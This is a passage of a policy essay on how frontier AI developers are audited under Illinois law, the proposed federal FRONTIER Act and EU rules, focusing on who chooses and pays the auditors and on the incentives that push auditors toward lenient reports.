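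Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, will test such a model. The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A developer may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

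Both exceptions have practical reasons, since qualified evaluators are scarce and testing every minor variant would waste their time. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies. It also sets the pay, schedule and terms of access, which influence whether evaluators come forward. A public call could therefore fail because of poor terms, even when there are enough experts.

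Even without the exceptions, the Code's duty covers the model, not how the company is run. A good result could therefore mislead readers about the rest of the company, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

### Why a weak framework can pass an audit

The audit duties in Illinois and in the lower federal tier do apply to the company. They are based on the frontier AI framework, in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Both texts define that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They also list the subjects a framework must address, such as the capabilities that trigger extra precautions and the security of model weights. But the developer largely decides where to set each trigger and what to do when a model reaches it.

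Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons before its staff use the model, and to stop work if it gives a novice substantial help. A second promises only to "consider relevant test results" before a public release. Both then run the test three weeks after their staff have started using the model. An auditor who checks compliance must report that the first developer broke its promise. The second passes because it promised less, even though it took the same risk.

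The FRONTIER Act would make this worse by fining large developers up to $1 million for each day they violate their own frameworks. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. The company could also amend its framework if it expected to violate it. Both the federal bill and the Illinois law allow 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, and neither requires anyone's approval.

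Publishing frameworks discourages vague ones to some extent, since journalists and rival companies can compare them and ridicule an empty one. The federal bill has a stronger remedy, because it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A vague framework would break the rules from the start if those requirements included actual limits on risk, but not if they only repeated the list of subjects. Developers would therefore have good reason to focus their lobbying on this regulation, since one weak sentence in it could make every later audit less strict.

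Compliance audits are still useful. They can reveal that a company is not doing what it tells the public it does. Whether a company complied is also a question that usually has a definite answer, which leaves auditors less discretion. Evidence from accounting and vehicle testing suggests that auditors are easiest to sway where they have the most discretion.

### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

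In the upper federal tier, a very large developer would have to retain a private verifier (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which is harder to judge than compliance. The assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally, so a developer could not escape it by delaying a release. The developer would also need a yearly compliance audit, because each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

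The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In the simplest form, a model with benefits B passes if B is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the losses it would cause.

This standard leaves a lot of room for pressure. If a developer forecasts $100 billion in benefits and the possible catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the model passes at any probability below 5%. If the developer's economists raise the forecast to $200 billion, the model passes at any probability below 10%, with no change to its safeguards. The developer knows its products best, so it would probably supply much of the forecast. The bill also gives no method for weighing deaths against economic gains. An auditor who wanted to please a client, or who had slowly come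 to see things the client's way, could favor the client with a single optimistic estimate.

A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would be harder to loosen in this way, because forecasting larger benefits would not raise it. But experts disagree on how to estimate such probabilities, and legislators would have to state openly how much risk they accept. The bill avoids that debate by leaving the question to the verifiers, who must decide it separately for each company.

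Both American audit duties also refer to professional standards that are still immature. Illinois requires audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the federal compliance audit is worded similarly. Those standards cover how to gather and document evidence, but not how much help with a weapon a model can acceptably give. Desai cites one sign of progress, a joint offering by an accountants' professional body and the certifier AIUC that combines a conventional examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, though it was not designed to decide whether a frontier model's catastrophic risks are acceptable.

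### Refusing an audit and failing one

A fine works only if paying it is worse than having the audit. In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more, so if a court counted a missed yearly audit as one violation, the first fine might be no more than the cost of the audit. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each, and the bad publicity might hurt the developer more than either fine.

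Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the law creates no right for private citizens to sue. If the attorney general chooses not to act, a developer can ignore the duty without being fined.

The federal bill is stricter. Because each day counts as a separate violation, a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million. A court could also order it to comply. Both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could sue, so it would be harder for one friendly official to protect a company. But if the US Attorney General files a case over the same violations, the state's case is paused while the federal one continues. A federal government that wanted to help a developer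 could therefore file its own case and pursue it slowly.

The bill is much weaker on a developer that has the audit and fails it. After an unfavourable adequacy assessment, the company must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill does not list a bad assessment, or rejecting the recommended repairs, as a punishable violation. It would require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, although the wording could refer to action by verifiers rather than developers. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up after honest audits were mostly those that could expect severe punishment, so a developer that can reject repairs without penalty has less reason to make them.

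The licensed verifier would have some powers that private contracts rarely provide. It could report violations directly to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary, not the verifier, could then restrict the model through an emergency order. Auditors in the lower tier would have a right to information, but no similar provision for reporting their findings to the authorities.

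The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits, but it does little to protect them from the developers they assess. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier that assessed it only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The immunity does not cover a developer's lawsuit over sales lost to a harsh report when no catastrophe has happened, which leaves the verifier to rely on ordinary law. Verifiers would therefore have more legal protection when they miss a danger than when they overstate one. Some protection from victims' claims may be necessary, since few firms could insure themselves against a catastrophe. But to keep auditors independent, the bill should also protect them from developers' lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

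### The dispute over state audit rules

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not "new" because it would predate the federal law. But the bill also forbids states to enforce such rules, which would make little sense if existing laws were exempt.

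Supporters of a single federal regime have a reasonable case. A developer sells the same model throughout the country, and if every state ordered its own audit, the few qualified auditors would spend much of their time re-examining the same controls. Levi and colleagues already describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. For the largest developers, the federal regime would also be more thorough than the Illinois one, which does not require anyone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

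So far, though, the patchwork of state laws is small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard. The states do not conflict on audits, because only Illinois requires them.

A single regime is also easier to capture. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, adjust the thresholds and license the verifiers. Pressure on that one office could weaken audits everywhere. Illinois's attorney general answers to a different electorate and could keep enforcing a state audit duty even if the federal government neglected its own. Congress could preserve that protection by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, though this would duplicate some work.

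The bar's exceptions would leave states some influence. States could still set rules for their own purchases of AI systems, so a state could perhaps refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed a stricter audit. SB 813 might also survive, because its audits are voluntary and so impose no obligation on developers. But neither purchasing rules nor SB 813 would give an auditor the right to enter a company without its consent.

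The bill has backing from both parties. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published its text and summary. In June, the two offices had produced a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose section on independent verification would also have protected whistleblowers. The July bill has no such protection, although employees who can speak safely are one of an auditor's few sources of information about records it has not been shown.

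Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. That gives it a reason to like the federal bill's bar on state rules, but Trump has also resisted new safety rules of any kind, and the bill contains many. In Illinois, SB 315 passed easily, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The companies may have wanted a credible audit, or they may have expected this one to be easy to pass, so their support doesn't show whether they would accept the stricter federal assessment.

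The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by then, it lapses, and a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it under a new number and take it through committee again. Its supporters could keep the text or fix its flaws.

The timing would need repair first. Suppose Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027. The bar on state rules would apply at once, because the bill gives it no later starting date, but developers would have until 1 July 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. The Illinois duty due to start on 1 January 2028 would not take effect, and no American law would require an audit during the first six months of that year.

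The adequacy assessment could take much longer. A very large developer would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to do the work. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the largest developers could go without an assessment indefinitely, while the states remained barred from requiring one. Congress could prevent this by delaying the bar on state requirements until federal auditors had delivered their first reports.

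## Deciding who selects the auditor

The American audit rules leave the choice of auditor with the company under audit. Illinois law, as quoted by DLA Piper, requires a large frontier developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year. The FRONTIER Act likewise requires developers to retain their own compliance auditors and licensed verifiers. The White House accord, as Mascellino summarises it, calls for an independent auditor without specifying who appoints one.

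AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the key flaw in plans for private verifiers is that developers would hire their own. It proposes mandatory insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would judge the risk. Lawmakers could instead keep the auditors and change who picks them.

| Who selects | What this protects against | What it costs | Where it applies now |
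|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Very little, though they can find a good technical match quickly | Almost nothing | Permitted in Illinois |
| An independent committee of the developer's board | Managers who want to hide problems from their own directors | Directors' time | Financial audits of companies listed on US exchanges |
| The developer, from an official list | Unqualified or sham auditors | A licensing body, and a delay while it sets up | EU certification of medical devices |
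| A regulator | Developers who shop for a lenient auditor | Expert staff to make the choice, and a risk of political favouritism | Special reviews of British financial firms; EU evaluations of AI models |
| A lottery | Shopping by developers and favouritism by officials | Some poor matches, and a pool large enough to draw from | Audits of Italian municipalities |

### Managers or a board committee

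A developer's managers know which systems matter and which outsiders understand them, but the manager who signs the auditor's contract may also be responsible for a product that a critical report would delay. After the Enron scandal, Congress took the choice of financial auditor away from the managers of listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes a committee of independent directors directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. These directors may not accept consulting fees from the company.

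The accord adopts only part of this model. An independent board committee will oversee the auditors and receive their reports, but the companies have not promised that the committee will choose them. The timetable Stan describes makes that choice less likely, because each company is due to hire its auditor by 31 December but only aims to hold a committee meeting by 31 January. At a company that doesn't yet have a committee, the new committee would inherit an auditor picked by managers. It could partly correct this by deciding at its first meeting whether to keep the auditor.

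Board committees are also better suited to choosing financial auditors than safety auditors. Shareholders elect the directors and are the main people a financial audit protects, so a committee that serves shareholders has good reason to want a strict auditor. A safety audit mainly protects the public, most of whom own no shares in the company, and shareholders lose money if a harsh finding delays a profitable model. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

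The two interests do overlap, since a catastrophe could also ruin the company. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A director who takes that warning seriously would want to hear bad news early, but might prefer to hear it privately, which is of little use to anyone outside the company.

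### An official list

Under the list model, a government decides which auditors are fit for the work and each developer picks one of them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the non-profit Fathom, argues for this model. Under Fathom's proposal, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate bodies. Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

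The model has had mixed success in state legislatures. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme this spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed this session.

Competition would keep the verifiers' technical standards high and up to date, as supporters expect, if verifiers won business by being accurate, but their customers are the developers. A list keeps out the worst auditors, but a developer can still hire the most lenient one on it. The car inspection stations in New York were all licensed too, and they competed by passing more cars.

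Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work under standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable ones. If every auditor had the same scope and access, a developer could no longer reward a firm for offering to examine less, though it could still prefer the firm whose past audits were least critical.

EU law on medical devices also makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer chooses among officially designated certifiers, but it may not apply to two of them at once for the same assessment. It must also disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another certifier refused. If a manufacturer withdraws its application before the certifier decides, the certifier must inform the others. A similar rule would be easy to administer in AI because there would be few verifiers to inform.

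### Appointment by a regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". It can approve the firm's choice of expert or appoint one itself, and it keeps a panel of firms it has already vetted. The regulator can therefore choose an expert suited to the problem it is worried about, if its own staff understand the problem well enough.

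The FRONTIER Act would partly create such a power. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could at any time order an extra assessment of a very large developer, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or to check that repairs had been made properly. The official could require either the developer to obtain the assessment or a licensed verifier to prepare it. The second option seems to let the official pick a verifier that the developer did not hire. The developer would probably have to cooperate, because the bill's duty to grant access is not limited to verifiers the developer has hired.

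Used this way, the power would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. A verifier that softened its findings would risk being contradicted by a competitor. But the bill does not require the second opinion to come from a different verifier, so a timid official could send the original one back to check its own work. Congress could prevent this by requiring a different verifier whenever the purpose is to reproduce a finding.

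### Assignment by lottery

In a lottery, neither the company nor an official picks the auditor. Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors this way in Gujarat, and Italy has used a similar method for local government since 2012. Italian municipal councils used to choose the auditors of their own accounts, but under the reform auditors were drawn at random from an official register of qualified people.

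The old auditors' terms ran out at different times, so some municipalities switched to the lottery earlier than others. Silvia Vannutelli (2022) compared them in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* and found that municipal finances improved after the switch. She didn't measure the accuracy of each audit, but the result suggests that random assignment can change how audited bodies behave outside pollution control too. In 2019 Italy gave part of the choice back to the councils by letting those with a three-member audit panel elect its chair.

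### How the European Commission can send its own experts

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers pick their own outside evaluators. But since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so when a developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives of the member states.

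The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

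Under Article 68, the Commission selects the panel's members and must find that each has expertise in AI, is independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and can work diligently, accurately and objectively. Outside experts it appoints under Article 92 must meet the same conditions. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest. Rules the Commission adopted in 2025 allow the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

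Reappointment could weaken the panel's independence, because a member who wants a second term has some reason not to embarrass the Commission, which decides whether to grant one. A single, longer term would remove that reason but make it harder to keep the panel's expertise current.

Article 92 is also narrower than a full audit, because the evaluation covers a model rather than the whole company. The Commission can choose whether to evaluate, whereas the American rules set a regular schedule. A legislature could combine the more neutral European choice of examiner with the wider scope of the proposed American adequacy assessment by having a public body appoint the verifier for that assessment.

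### Protecting an auditor from dismissal

Choosing an auditor neutrally does little to protect independence if the developer can replace the auditor after a bad report. Where the law requires a new engagement each year, as in Illinois, the developer can let the contract end and hire someone else without having to dismiss the auditor.

A developer could also end the auditor's contract before the final report exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 30 days from receiving its compliance audit to publish a redacted copy. Suppose an auditor shares a critical draft in May and the developer ends the contract in June. The auditor never delivers a final report, so there is nothing to publish, and a new auditor can start over. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors. This is fair to the companies, but it also gives them early warning of bad news.

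The bill protects licensed verifiers somewhat better. They must send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer cannot suppress a finished one. But the bill's sections on auditing and verification set no minimum term for either kind of auditor and no conditions for replacing one.

For decades, company-audit law has dealt with the risk that a company will dismiss an auditor it disagrees with. In the EU, a company may dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include disagreements about accounting treatment or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves before the end of its term, both the company and the auditor must notify the public body that oversees auditors and explain why. The auditor's account matters because a company can call almost any departure a mutual decision.

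American law relies more on public disclosure. A listed company can replace its auditor without proving good cause, but it must report the change to the SEC within four business days. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed and describe any important disagreements from the previous two financial years and the months since. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with that account, and the company must file the letter publicly. Auditing standards also require the incoming auditor to ask the outgoing one about disagreements with management and the reasons for the change.

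*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examines companies whose auditors had just warned for the first time that the business might not survive. Companies with more independent board audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. These companies may also have been better run in other ways, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

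For frontier AI, these rules suggest a fixed term of several years, with early dismissal only for stated reasons such as incompetence or a breach of security. EU law sets a one-year minimum for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, which would be too short here. An auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems, and yearly renewal would let the developer punish the auditor by ending the contract. With a single three-year term that can't be renewed, the auditor would have no next contract to protect. But a developer might have to keep a mediocre auditor for three years, since mediocrity is hard to prove.

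Notice to the regulator would also have to include the auditor's draft findings. Otherwise, a developer could cite security as its reason for dismissing the auditor, and the regulator could not tell whether the auditor had been careless or had only criticized the developer. The outgoing auditor should send the same draft to its successor so that the work is not lost.

The Under Secretary could probably introduce such rules for licensed verifiers without a new law, because the FRONTIER Act allows any rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. The Act gives the Under Secretary no similar general power over the auditors who check compliance. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois law takes effect a year before the audits begin, which leaves the legislature time to add a rule on dismissal. For now, the public may have to depend on employees to reveal improper dismissals. According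 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels. An employee could use these channels to report that the company had dropped its auditor over an unfavorable draft, but only if the employee knew the reason.

### Whether there are enough auditors to assign

A common objection to lotteries and appointments is that there are too few qualified auditors. There is no official count, but the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on how many licensed verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

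The indirect evidence suggests that there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues list the need to increase the supply of auditors quickly among the most urgent challenges. They come from 27 named organisations, but most of these are universities, policy institutes and other bodies whose main work is not testing frontier models. The exceptions include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This count covers only the co-authors of one paper, so it leaves out many commercial firms.

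The number of organisations that qualify also depends on the standard. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the developer's team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. Few organisations, if any, could meet that standard alone for a company that designs models, runs data centres and guards against foreign spies.

A shortage of auditors affects a lottery more than other selection methods because a lottery needs spare capacity. Suppose eight firms are qualified, but for one developer, two have a conflict of interest, one has just finished its term and three are fully booked. The draw is then between two firms. The developer still can't choose the more lenient one, but either firm can guess that it will soon audit that developer again.

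The FRONTIER Act could make the shortage worse, because every existing very large developer has one year to hire a verifier once a single licensed verifier has room for one client. If no other verifier were licensed in that year, only one developer could comply, and the rest could face daily fines. They would press the Under Secretary to license more applicants quickly, including weak ones. It would be safer to start the one-year period only when licensed verifiers had room for every developer covered.

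The shortage of expert auditors is a weaker reason to let developers choose their own than it first appears. Six companies need the same number of audits whoever picks the auditors, and letting developers choose does not create more experts. It may even slow the growth of the field, because developers can keep returning to firms they know. An official who assigns audits can reserve some for new firms, which gives those firms a reason to train staff.

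Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do. The FRONTIER Act would permit this for licensed verifiers. The lead verifier would stay responsible for the whole assessment, and its subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. A regulator would therefore only need to find enough neutral lead auditors, who could bring in specialists.

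### When a biased expert finds more than a neutral outsider

Even with enough auditors, a poorly matched one may miss more serious problems than a biased one hides. The public learns about a problem only if the auditor finds and reports it, so if an auditor finds a share *c* of the serious problems and reports a share *h* of those, the public learns about *c* × *h* of them.

Suppose the developer's chosen expert finds 80% of the problems but reports only 60% of those, so that 48% become public. An assigned outsider who finds only 40% but reports them all does worse, and would need to find more than 48% to do better. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured what share of problems auditors of frontier AI developers find or report. The chosen expert may also help by privately telling the developer about problems left out of the report, which the developer may then fix.

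An auditor that fears losing a client has the most reason to omit the finding that would stop a release, which is the one the public most needs. Readers also cannot see this omission, whereas an honest auditor that lacks some expertise can at least state what it was unable to examine.

Regulators can reduce the problem of poor matches by limiting each draw to auditors with the right skills for that developer and giving them a long enough term to learn. They could also appoint a second auditor alongside the one the developer chooses. France has long required companies that publish group accounts to have two audit firms, which share responsibility for the opinion. In AI, the developer's auditor could contribute its familiarity with the company, and the assigned auditor could check what the first left out. Brundage and colleagues' estimate implies that two audits at the second assurance level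 would cost at least $2 million, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. The additional experts' time would be a greater burden than the money.

### When the regulator has its own interests

If a regulator appoints the auditor, the choice may reflect a politician's bias instead of the developer's. A government in dispute with one company could send it the harshest auditor available and send a friendly company the mildest. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers as well as license them would give more power to an office already exposed to political pressure. The European Commission also has political interests, including trade relations with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based.

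A lottery answers this objection better than appointment does, because an official who cannot choose the auditor cannot use the choice to reward or punish a company. But if an official admits only friendly firms to the register, any draw will produce a friendly auditor. The body that decides who joins the register and the body that runs the draw should therefore not be under the same minister's control.

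Developers also need a limited right to object to the auditor drawn for them. They will be giving a firm they did not choose access to their most valuable secrets, and that firm may have a conflict of interest that the regulator missed. But if developers could reject an auditor without giving a reason, they could keep doing so until they got a lenient one. A neutral panel could hear objections based on conflicts of interest, security or missing expertise, and order a new draw only if it found the objection justified.

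## Deciding who pays

An auditor that a developer did not choose may still depend on that developer's money. Choosing an auditor and paying it are separate decisions, so a law can take either one away from the developer without taking the other. The money can come from the audited company, all developers through a levy, taxpayers, donors or insurers. Any of these funders can stop paying, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend them.

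### Fees from the audited company

California's SB 813 lets a designated verifier accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make a payment or its size depend on the results (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must add these conditions to its criteria for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028. Each verifier must then send the agency and the legislature a yearly report describing any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

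The market-rate condition makes it harder to disguise a bribe as a generous fee, but it does little to prevent fees that are too low. Plants in Gujarat paid the market rate, which was well below the cost of a proper audit. Audits of frontier developers are so new that they hardly have a market rate yet, and the first few contracts could set it too low. The agency could prevent this by requiring fees to cover a minimum amount of staff time and testing.

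The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has a similar ban for the auditors who check compliance. A developer could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. But the bill's section on licensed verifiers contains no such ban. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, including a duty to report their sources of funding and revenue, and could add a ban in those rules. Putting the ban in the Act would be safer, because a later Under Secretary could repeal a regulation.

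The bill also requires the Under Secretary to find that each verifier has shown its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". A strict reading would exclude any firm that depends on developers' fees. Since the bill directs developers to retain the verifiers and names no other payer, the Under Secretary will have to accept some dependence, and the bill sets no limit on how much.

A contract can also have the effect of a contingent fee without breaking the ban. Suppose a developer agrees to pay half the fee when it accepts the final report, and then keeps asking for revisions. The total is fixed, but the auditor doesn't receive that half until the developer is satisfied. Requiring the developer to pay the whole fee into a neutral account before work starts would prevent this.

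### Why a fixed fee can still reward a soft report

Banning contingent fees doesn't solve the larger problem that auditors hope to be hired again. An example with invented figures shows how much larger this problem can be.

An auditor earns a fixed $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, so $10 million of future income is at stake. A critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $4 million. If the auditor softens the report, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business and legal bills. That is an expected penalty of $1 million, so softening the report leaves the auditor $3 million better off on average.

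If the developer also offered a $500,000 bonus for a good result, the auditor would gain $3.5 million by softening its findings, and a ban on contingent fees would remove only a seventh of that gain.

In general, an auditor gains financially from a soft report when *d* × *F* is greater than *q* × *L*. Here *d* is the added chance of losing the client after an unfavorable report, *F* is the future income from that client, *q* is the chance that a soft report is exposed, and *L* is the auditor's loss if it is.

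| Arrangement | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of a bad report | Expected cost of a soft report | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 5% | $4 million | $1 million | Soft report, by $3 million |
| Common fund pays, developer still chooses | 5% | $4 million | $1 million | Soft report, by $3 million |
| Common fund pays, neutral body assigns | 5% | $0 | $1 million | Honest report, by $1 million |
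| Developer chooses and pays | 25% | $4 million | $5 million | Honest report, by $1 million |
| Common fund pays, neutral body assigns | 25% | $0 | $5 million | Honest report, by $5 million |

In this example, pooling auditors' pay makes no difference if the developer can still switch auditors. It works only if whoever assigns the next audit disregards how harsh the last report was. If the developer both pays and chooses the auditor, the chance of a dishonest report being exposed must exceed 20% before honest reporting is more profitable for the auditor.

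The example counts all lost income as a loss, but an auditor that loses a client also saves the cost of doing the work. If only a quarter of the income were profit, the expected loss would fall to $1 million and the two sides would balance. That assumption fits a large firm that can move its staff to other clients. But a specialist in frontier AI has few other clients, and other developers may avoid it after seeing a harsh report.

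Few auditors would make this calculation explicitly. If the theory of unconscious bias is right, the prospect of future work affects what they sincerely believe, and an auditor who believes a lenient report is accurate has little fear of exposure. This is a reason to remove the developer's influence over the auditor's future work rather than rely on punishment alone.

### Limits on income from one client

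EU company-audit law bans contingent fees and tries to limit how much an auditor depends on one client. Under Article 4 of Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that receives more than 15% of its total fees from one listed company, bank or insurer for three years in a row must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it how to protect the auditor's independence. The committee must consider whether a second auditor should review the work before the report is issued. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee may let the auditor continue for at most two more years.

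The cap takes effect slowly. A client can supply more than 15% of an auditor's income for about five years, which is as long as the future contract in the example. That period includes an extension granted by the client's own committee. In AI, a regulator could decide whether to grant the extension instead.

An auditor with a $2 million client would need more than $13 million in total fees to stay under a 15% cap, and few specialist evaluators could reach that. A strict cap would therefore favour the big accounting firms, where one AI developer's fees would be a small share of income. But the partner in charge may still depend on that client, so at large firms the cap should apply to the audit team as well as the whole firm.

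A cap also leaves the $4 million expected loss in the example unchanged, but it makes the auditor more likely to survive the loss, which matters most when one client could otherwise put it out of business. A regulator could start with a high limit and lower it as more auditors enter the field. In the meantime, it could require an assigned second auditor to review the work for any client that supplies more than 15%.

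### A levy paid into a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for the top companies, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors between companies and give the assessors a protected channel to report interference.

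One proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recruit the founding members and provide the first money. This could get the fund started quickly, but companies that join voluntarily can also leave. If one company supplied a third of the budget, its threat to leave after a harsh report would worry every assessor the fund employed. Legally requiring developers to pay would remove that threat.

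Under a levy on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing power could pay very little, because capital spending mostly means buildings and equipment. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds use a better measure, which counts spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation regardless of how the company's accountants classify it.

At 0.05% of that broader measure, a developer just above the bill's upper threshold that spent $10 billion over three years would pay about $1.7 million a year. That could cover an audit at AAL-2, the second assurance level, but not at AAL-3. A developer at the lower threshold of $1 billion would pay about $170,000 a year, less than the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. The largest developers would have to subsidise the smaller ones, or the rate would have to be higher.

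The bill already includes a small levy on large developers, which would fund only the running of a yearly registration system. A company that registered or paid late would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Congress could extend the levy to cover audits, but the Under Secretary would then control both the verifiers' licences and their income unless a separate body ran the fund.

American financial auditing combines a levy with private fees. Listed companies pay a compulsory levy, based largely on their market value, that funds the PCAOB, the board that inspects auditors. Each company still pays its own auditor. The levy keeps the inspectors from depending on any one company, but it doesn't change the auditors' incentives the way the Gujarat experiment did.

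A fund also has to decide how to pay. An auditor paid a flat fee can increase its profit by doing less work, while one paid by the hour gains from doing more than necessary. The fund could agree on a budget of hours for each audit, require the auditor to publish the hours it spent, and pay extra when the auditor finds something that needs investigation. Without the extra pay, an auditor would lose money by following up a suspicious record.

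Taxpayers could pay instead. Auditors would then not depend on the industry, but their money would come from a yearly budget that politicians can cut. It would also make the public pay to check some of the world's richest companies. Public money is easier to justify as a start-up grant for auditors, or as a reserve that keeps an audit going when a developer disputes its bill.

### Donations and free computing credits

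Donations already pay for some of the best-known evaluators. METR lists foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute as supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR's rule used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees who were not senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current ban is clearer, because an employee with valuable shares can have much the same financial interest as an executive.

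But METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges (2026) objects in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars does not make METR independent. The article gives no source for that valuation, but the principle is sound. If METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens, free ones save it money, and the developer can stop providing them.

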